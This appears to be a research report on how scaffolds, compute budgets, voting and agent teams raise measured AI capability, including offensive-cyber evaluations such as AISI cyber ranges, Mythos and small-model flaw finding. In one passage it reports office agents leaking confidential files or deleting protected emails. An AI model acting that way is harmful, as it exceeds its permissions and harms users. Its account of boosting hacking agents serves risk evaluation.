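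*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. On a test of collecting trade records, agents based on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, while the scoring method checked the form of the answer rather than its content. When the team left these decisions to the models and compared their answers with the true records, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Different models may therefore get similar scores because the test leaves them little to do.

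### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

Several results suggest that better models benefit less from scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the elaborate scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. Qian and colleagues also had five builders write scaffolds for Gemini-3.5-flash. Its score, initially 0.76, rose by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini with the same builders, and it fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* reports that adding search trees, separate planners or teams of agents to a plain coding scaffold often made capable models perform worse.

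Part of this pattern follows from the percentage scale, because a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points. If a scaffold always added 1 to the log-odds of success, it would raise a 50% success rate to 73%, but a 95% rate only to 98%. The second gain looks small even though it removes more than half of the remaining failures.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Whether stronger models' results varied less between scaffolds depended on the score required to pass a task. When the passing score was 0.8, they varied less, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation between scaffolds. When a pass required full marks, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Stronger models may have varied less under the easier standard because they had little room to improve.

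Hu and colleagues tested the claim more directly with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in two scaffolds, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. On software repair, the complex scaffold helped more capable models less. On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the more capable models could use it reliably. They used samples of just 70 and 54 tasks for the open-ended work and turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the pattern may differ for models in normal use.

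Other results are consistent with those from the open-ended tasks. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the weakest model gained 39 points from the two additions, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, gained 63. The *AgentIdeaBench* results followed the same pattern.

The claim therefore seems right for familiar tasks that developers have trained their models to do in a plain scaffold, but wrong as a general rule. For harder tasks, a model may need to reach a certain level before it can use a complex scaffold at all. Zhang and colleagues add that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, instead of removing them. As models take over a scaffold's old functions, developers can add new functions for harder work.

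Adding components doesn't always help, even with strong models. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested the agent on writing whole programs. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files gave fairly steady gains, as did helper agents designed for the task, but automatically shortening the agent's history could lower the score. A combination of components added 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

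A higher score may also mean that an agent has become more reliable without being able to do anything new. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes reliability from new ability by giving agents more attempts at each problem. In one case, an optimised scaffold raised overall success on the first attempt but left the agent less able to solve harder problems. Another scaffold, optimised for classifying text, slightly improved first-attempt scores on two unfamiliar datasets, but with 64 attempts per problem it did worse than the original scaffold on every unfamiliar dataset.

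This distinction affects how dangerous a gain is. Someone who can retry freely and recognise a success may gain little from better reliability, because the old agent would eventually have succeeded. Reliability matters much more to someone who gets only one chance or can't tell which attempt worked.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

Nearly all these experiments used harmless tasks, such as repairing software, managing calendars and answering questions about stories. Even within medicine, the scaffold's share varied considerably between kinds of task, so none of these percentages apply directly to dangerous capabilities. Tests of hacking ability under different scaffolds provide more direct evidence.

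The office experiment by Li and colleagues includes some harmful behaviour, though by accident rather than through misuse. In 24 of its tasks, an agent could do damage by, for example, leaking confidential files or deleting protected emails. Without the instruction files or the prompt with general rules, the models took harmful actions in 0% to 4% of attempts. With both, the rate rose to between 7% and 23%. The instruction files increased harmful actions, while the prompt partly offset the increase.

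The models looked safe at first mainly because they couldn't operate the services. A safety test that leaves out documentation or tools that users will later supply could also make a model look safer than it is.

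## Why joining parts can produce a sudden jump

In the office experiment by Li and colleagues, a prompt and some instruction files took models from failing almost all of their tasks to finishing roughly half. A jump like this can happen without a better model when each step of a long task becomes slightly more reliable, when agents catch each other's mistakes, or when a system gets the last component it needs.

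### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^50. That is about 8% when p is 95%, 61% when p is 99%, and 95% when p is 99.9%. Raising p from 95% to 99.9% adds about five points on a test of single steps, but it turns an agent that usually fails the 50-step task into one that usually succeeds.

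Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to give the longest task, H, that a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a 693-step task. When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate.

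They also tested how well models carry out someone else's plan. Each model received a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

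Models also made more mistakes on later turns when Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The simple formula therefore overestimates how often some agents succeed. It can also underestimate success, because it assumes that an agent never notices and corrects a mistake.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many of these additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 one in 1,900 and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. All three 2025 models would look nearly perfect on a short test.

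A long chain doesn't make progress sudden by itself. The error rate has to fall about 22-fold for success on a long task to rise from 10% to 90%. METR found that the length of software task that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months, which in this formula means the error rate was halving. At that pace, the rise from 10% to 90% would take more than two and a half years. Adding a component that cut the error rate many times over could make it happen much faster.

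### Voting and checking

Voting can cut the error rate that much. Suppose an odd number of copies of a model, n, answer the same question. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly k copies are right. For three copies, the sum is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table applies the formula to a model that gets 90% of steps right.

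| Copies voting on each step | Reliability of each step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 24% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 65% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 87% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 96% |

The model is the same in every row. Voting helps only if the copies are right more often than they are wrong. Nine copies that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

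A reliable check can do more than a vote. A system that can tell whether an answer is right, for instance by running a program to see if it works, needs only one correct attempt. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, while a majority vote among such agents would almost always be wrong.

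Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had generally failed beyond five or six disks. The team's system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

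1. It gives the move to new agents, which see only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. Each agent proposes the next move and the position that would result. MAKER discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning.
3. It collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, and then passes the new position on.

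If the right answer has only one rival, it wins this vote with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose each agent makes one error in 1,000 moves, which is roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers. Without voting, the chance of finishing the puzzle is effectively zero. The chance is 35% if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and 99.9% if it must lead by three. At this error rate, each vote added to the required lead lets the system handle a task about a thousand times as long.

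MAKER required a lead of three votes and completed the puzzle without an error. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning model. However, the prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out, and a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment shows that voting can make a very long chain reliable once someone has divided the task into small steps with clear answers. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with agents that divide up a task themselves, in this case multiplying large numbers. The researchers don't know how many important problems can be divided this way.

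Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped their models only slightly, probably because the vote came after many steps rather than after each one. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete 500 steps without a mistake less than 1% of the time, so copies of it will rarely agree on the right final answer.

### When copies make the same mistake

The voting formulas assume independent errors, but copies of one model share the same training and often the same prompt. Suppose that on 2% of steps, all the copies give the same wrong answer. No number of votes can then raise the reliability of a step above 98%, or the chance of completing 50 steps without an error above 36%. For a 95% chance of completing MAKER's million moves, such shared errors would have to occur on fewer than one step in 20 million.

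In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that went wrong both times. But in the full run, when they counted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt for each copy or using several different models, although models that learned from similar data may still share some errors.

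Letting agents discuss their answers can make their errors less independent, because one agent may persuade the others of something false. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of when networks of agents work reliably. It leaves debate out of its basic model because a message in a debate can be confident and persuasive but wrong.

### The last missing part

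Some tasks need several components at once. If a task needs five, a system with four fails every time, and adding the fifth seems to produce the entire gain. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) describes production of this kind and is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Similarly, the program in Arthur and Polak's simulation never found an adder after they removed one intermediate circuit.

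Testing components one at a time can't reveal this kind of jump. A tester who adds each of the five to a bare model separately will see no improvement and may conclude that none of them matters. Of the 32 ways to include or leave out five components, only the one that includes all five works.

Experiments that isolate a missing part are rare. The closest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and compress its history when it grew long. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

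OpenAI chose that game as an illustration and changed two settings at once, so the result doesn't prove that memory was the only missing part. Later models did well even in the standard scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A component that one model needs may therefore help its successor only modestly.

### Systems that beat their best single model

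ARC-AGI-2 is an older test from the same organisation, ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Because the rule must fit all the examples, a system can check a proposed rule against them before answering. Many successful systems use a refinement loop, in which they propose a solution, test it on the examples and use the result to improve it.

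ARC Prize (2025) verified a refinement system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro. The system scored 54%, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, and much of the improvement may therefore come from spending more on inference. With GPT-5.2, Poetiq reported 75% at under $8 per puzzle, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

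Unlike Poetiq's verified system, which used one model, the system in Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* combined three. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 worked on the same ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by trial and error, and together they solved many more than any one did alone. The comparison counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt is right, which favours a varied group. For example, if two models each solve 30% of the puzzles and half of those are the same, together they solve 45%. To benefit in practice, a user still needs a way to pick out the right attempt.

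Single models soon overtook both systems. The best single-model score rose from 54.2% at the start of 2026 to 84.6% by late February, according to Imbue (2026), an AI company. The later score belongs to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for much longer. On one puzzle that ARC Prize examined, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens, compared with 96 for Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize had predicted that developers would build refinement into their own products, which makes it harder to say what counts as a single model.

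By December 2026, systems had little room left to improve on the test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of that year's contest scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous winner, and that four teams passed 85%. One entry ran an open-weight model on four modest chips and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several agents wrote and tested programs, and another agent revised their answers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Some of those choices involved further training, so recombination does not explain the whole score.

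Rising scores on ARC-AGI-2 may also overstate progress in general reasoning. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data included similar puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the test's colour code correctly without being told it.

### When more agents make things worse

The systems that did well on ARC-AGI-2 often used far more computation than a single model. By contrast, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total budget, tools and prompts. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a lead agent that assigned the work and combined the results, some had agents that debated as equals, and some did both. In others, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs.

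| Task | Single agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | About 56% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Averaged over all tasks and team types, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely. Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a short series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team had separate agents research the recipe and check the inventory,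 which added messages but no useful information.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination still used up part of the budget. This rule is weak on its own, since single agents scored below 45% on three of the six tasks but teams achieved a large gain on only one of them. How easily the task divides seems to matter more.

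The study also found that teams of separate agents had 17.2 times the "error amplification" of a single agent, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. These figures measure extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the rate of failed tasks, which rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The results also aren't evidence against voting, because the program that joined the separate agents' outputs didn't compare their answers or take a majority.

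The Towers of Hanoi is just as sequential as crafting in Minecraft, yet MAKER solved it. Its budget let it pass the complete position from one agent to the next and vote on every move. In the teams that Kim and colleagues tested, agents had to summarise what they knew in messages and share a fixed budget. Many agents can therefore work on a sequential task, but only if each one receives everything it needs and the system catches mistakes along the way.

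The study's results are somewhat uncertain because each combination attempted only 20 software repair tasks and 20 command-line tasks, and newer models may coordinate better. A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), also found a limit to useful team size. When agents built web applications together, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use measures efficiency rather than success, so a larger team might still be worthwhile for someone with a big enough budget.

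### Whether the jumps are real

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew because of the way researchers scored tests. For example, if a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises gradually from 60% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 8% to 59%. Progress would look much steadier if the test gave credit for each correct digit.

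The critics are right that the improvement behind a sudden jump can be gradual, because a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long chain of steps. This makes some jumps predictable. Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on a sample of steps, calculated how large a lead in votes an answer needed, and then solved the full puzzle with that setting. Jumps that depend on a missing part are harder to predict, since partial scores don't show when someone will supply it.

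The outcome can change suddenly even when progress on the steps is gradual. A burglar who has opened two of three locks still can't get in. All-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure harm when an unfinished attempt does no damage, nobody can complete the missing steps, and a failure ends the attempt.

Often at least one of these conditions doesn't hold, so a system can be dangerous well before it passes an all-or-nothing test. If an agent completes 48 of 50 steps, a skilled person may be able to do the other two. If it succeeds 8% of the time and the user can safely try 25 times, the chance of at least one success is about 88%. Some harms also build up gradually, as when each leaked file exposes more people. Developers therefore need to know how often an agent finishes, how far it gets, and how many attempts a user could make.

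### General capability in a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that general capability may first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single model. In principle, an agent that lacks a skill needed for a task could pass the work to another agent that has it. In *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI similarly argues that the most capable AI systems will be collections of specialised agents, though the company has an interest in the idea because it builds such systems.

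If the hypothesis is right, safety tests of individual models could miss what a network can do, as with the diffusion effects that Goemans and colleagues describe. For misuse, there is already direct evidence that testing models separately is not enough. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

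The evidence that a network would reach general capability first is much weaker. MAKER and the ARC-AGI-2 systems each beat single models on one narrow kind of problem, while Kim and colleagues found a large benefit from teams on only one of six tasks. A general network would also have to match each task to a suitable agent and pass on the right information, and a model good enough to do that might need less help from specialist agents. On ARC-AGI-2, single models overtook Poetiq's verified score within a few months. A network might have only a short lead, but during that time developers could underestimate what people can do with models already in use.

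## Tests of hacking ability under different scaffolds and budgets

Researchers can measure hacking ability better than most other dangerous capabilities. In many security tests, an agent succeeds if it obtains a hidden piece of text called a flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer. Researchers can also copy a vulnerable system many times and have the same model attack each copy with different tools or a larger budget, without harming anyone.

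The tests range from short exercises on one skill to simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, where an agent must complete a long series of steps. Many of them soon become too easy for models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that models now take only months to master tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years.

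### What $36 of computing added to an older model

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one specialised chip, which cost less than $36. The Princeton-led team always started from the same open-weight model from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in the same existing scaffold. The imagined attacker had no help from experts, stronger models or outside information.

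The agent initially solved an average of 58% of 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high school students. Within the budget, the best method raised that success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to about 81%, which is roughly eight more challenges solved.

Some of this increase comes from how successes are counted. The 58% is for a single attempt, while the higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts worked. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can study a private copy of a program and start again after each failure, but not to one who faces a live system that blocks access after a few mistakes. An attacker facing a live system has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and also by having it redesign its scaffold, but these methods tended to need more computing.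 With a small budget, most of the extra risk therefore came from targets that allow repeated attempts.

The experiment is good evidence that testing an unmodified agent can understate the risk. The 40% figure doesn't apply to current models, because they have much less room to improve on tasks this easy. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every leading model has fully solved the UK AI Security Institute's basic hacking tasks since at least February 2026.

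### Larger budgets and newer models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since 2023. It measures their hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that would take an expert about 16 minutes.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was also doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI kept the budget at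 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold, so these gains came mainly from newer models.

AISI also measured the effect of budget in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), which gives approximate task lengths for one recent model and for the leading edge at the time, each with a small and a large budget. The table adds the ratios between these lengths.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the larger budget |
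|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6-fold |
| Leading edge, July 2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7-fold |
| Gain from newer models | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 21-fold for both changes together |

The larger budget produced a 7-fold gain, which newer models would have taken about 13 months to produce at AISI's earlier pace of one doubling every 4.7 months. The larger budget was also cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in its tests with the security company Irregular, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60.

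Averaged over the two possible orders on a logarithmic scale, the budget accounts for about 60% of the 21-fold gain and the newer models for about 40%. As with the splits between model and scaffold, the models' share would be larger if the comparison covered a wider range of them. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, because AISI's longest task in May was 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

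The budget's effect also depends on the model. Before November 2025, AISI and Irregular had rarely seen a larger budget change the results, because models lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models use large budgets better. For models released in the year to July 2026, progress was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If task length doubled every five months at the lower budget, it would double roughly every three months at the higher one.

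The scaffold also contributed. AISI added a tool that compresses an agent's history to fit the model's limited working memory, and without something like this, a model might not be able to use 50 million tokens. AISI says it can't precisely divide the gains between scaffold and model. But the scaffold can't explain all of them, because newer models gained more from extra tokens than older models with the same type of scaffold.

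### Simulated attacks on whole networks

One of AISI's cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

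A newer model completed six more steps at the same budget, but finishing the attack also required a large budget. No model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could finish it.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same product name, so a model's safety test results can go out of date even when its developer hasn't announced a new model.

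These ranges are easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off alarms has no consequences. More attempts and longer runs probably help less against a defended network, where each mistake could end the attack.

### Systems built to find flaws for defenders

Some of the most elaborate scaffolds in computer security are defensive. Google's Big Sleep is an early example. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Their systems combined existing language models with older methods of program analysis. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

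The contest shows that teams can build useful systems from available parts at a modest price. No team entered the same models without a system around them, so the contest didn't measure how much the systems added to the models.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a larger system, MDASH, in which more than 100 agents based on several models look for flaws, debate them and try to prove they are real. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private test, with no false alarms. It also found four critical flaws in Windows components.

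MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, which tests whether a system can reproduce 1,507 known flaws. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Beats Anthropic and OpenAI on Key Cybersecurity Test* gives scores of 83.1% for Mythos and 81.8% for GPT-5.5, so MDASH failed on about a third fewer tasks than Mythos. But these figures don't compare the same model with and without the system, or hold the budget constant. Microsoft later added a specialised model that can handle up to 90% of the system's tasks, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, so later results also reflect new training.

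### Whether small models can match Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model unusually good at finding unknown flaws and building working attacks from them. If older or smaller models in a good system could do the same, restricting one model would give little protection.

Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system matters more than the model. He founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. According to The Next Web, AISLE claims its product finds flaws about ten times more cost-efficiently than models such as Mythos.

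Fort's first test used two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. He gave eight small or cheap models the relevant piece of code, with some context. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

Critics objected that selecting the relevant code for the models had removed the hard part, which is finding it among an operating system's millions of lines. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone paid to test security by attempting break-ins), adds that the OpenBSD prompt hinted at what to look for. The models also raised false alarms. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, only one recognised in all three attempts that the flaw was gone.

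Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find it. None gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, three leading models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time. They still struggled with the OpenBSD flaw, which Claude Opus 4.6 fully explained once in eight attempts. Semgrep didn't run Mythos under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show how much better Mythos would have done.

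Fort replied in *System Over Model* with a simple program that shows a small model every file in turn and then makes it recheck its findings. Six models each scanned the whole FreeBSD file three times and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. On the repaired file, they raised a false alarm in only one run. Fort also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without telling the models where to look. Hundreds of findings passed the program's checks, and people and coding assistants then reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

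Both companies tested GPT-5.4 on the same FreeBSD file. It named the right function first in 2 of 8 attempts with Semgrep's plain prompt, and found the flaw in all 3 attempts with Fort's program. This suggests a large gain from the scaffold, but there were few attempts and the companies scored them differently. Fort also wrote the program after the flaw was public, and designed its prompts for flaws of that general type. He expects the program to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full product found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and he doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw with it.

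*System Over Model, Tested*, a later outside test by clearbluejar, ran Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Clearbluejar sells training in this kind of work, so it also has a commercial interest. In the first run, neither model reported the flaw as a confirmed finding. On repeated scans of the relevant file, one model found the flaw all 17 times. The other model's finding passed the program's checks in 11 of 14 tries.

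False alarms were a bigger problem. One of the first runs reported 30 findings as confirmed, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw. An extra checking stage, using the same model, reduced the 30 to 5. When clearbluejar tested that stage separately on the known flaw, the stage kept it all five times. The results support the claim that a better system helps small models, but no single run both found the known flaw among the 50 files and removed most of the false alarms.

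| Test on the FreeBSD flaw | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The relevant code, with context | All 8 models found it |
| Semgrep | The relevant function | 3 leading models identified its nature in every attempt |
| Semgrep | The whole file and a plain prompt | GPT-5.4 named the right function first in 2 of 8 attempts, and the other models never did |
| Fort, second test | The whole file, through his program | 6 models found it in 13 of 18 runs |
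| clearbluejar | About 50 files, through Fort's program | Neither of 2 models confirmed it in the first run |

Other results show small and public models doing better with more preparation. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a small open-weight model found three real flaws that much larger models had missed, but only after the company divided the work into six narrow tasks. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used two large public models in an open-source scaffold. At least one of them reproduced three of Anthropic's published examples, including the OpenBSD flaw. Both reproduced two other examples only partly.

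By August 2026, Semgrep could test Mythos itself, though only in Anthropic's security scaffold. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 144 confirmed flaws of one type, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. Mythos found 20, or 13.9%. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 found 16.0% with a standard prompt, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. But Anthropic's scaffold searched for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match Mythos's findings to the known flaws.

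In the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of the flaws with its best scaffold as with its worst. With the standard prompt, the best model found 5.7 times as many as the worst. One of the scaffolds is a Semgrep product, and all the results concern a single type of flaw, so they don't establish that scaffolds matter more than models in general.

Counts of published flaws don't consistently favor either AISLE or Anthropic's Mythos. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three credited flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE and one for Anthropic in an April 2026 release of OpenSSL. In curl, a tool for transferring data, the maintainers accepted one of the five flaws Mythos reported. AISLE later claimed credit for six of ten further curl flaws awaiting publication. Firefox's developers fixed 271 flaws in April 2026 that they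 credited Mythos with finding, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* These counts don't show how much money or expert time each team spent, or how hard it searched each project.

Finding a flaw is also different from building a working attack. The penetration tester's review cites ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Mythos reached the most severe outcome on 16 to 18 of them, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Fort asked his models to reason about attacks but didn't have them build any, and he accepts that Mythos may be well ahead at building them. The evidence therefore supports his claim for some kinds of flaw-finding, especially when reviewers can remove false alarms, but it doesn't show that small models can do everything that made Anthropic restrict Mythos.

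### The HAWK result

HAWK was a proposed standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was using it to protect real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. HAWK's team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reports.

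The model, scaffold, budget and researcher all contributed. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* describes the scaffold as similar to Claude Code. The $100,000 would have paid for about 10,000 of AISI's average attempts at 50 million tokens, but it is far less than the cost of developing a leading model.

The researcher's contribution is hard to judge. Willison (2026) quotes prompts from the project in which a researcher complains that the models assume the problem is impossible and urges them to keep looking for something worth publishing. These prompts seem to come from a second part of the project, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality, so the guidance may have differed too. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires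 human intervention* (2026) reports that in ordinary security work, too, companies found the newest models did best alongside experienced researchers who could check and direct them.

To separate these contributions, Anthropic would have to repeat the work with an older model, with a smaller budget, and with a researcher who gave no advice. Even then, if an older model failed at any budget and Mythos failed without guidance, nobody could say how much the model and the guidance each contributed. A single success also doesn't show how often the same effort would fail on other schemes.

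### How much of the gain comes from recombination

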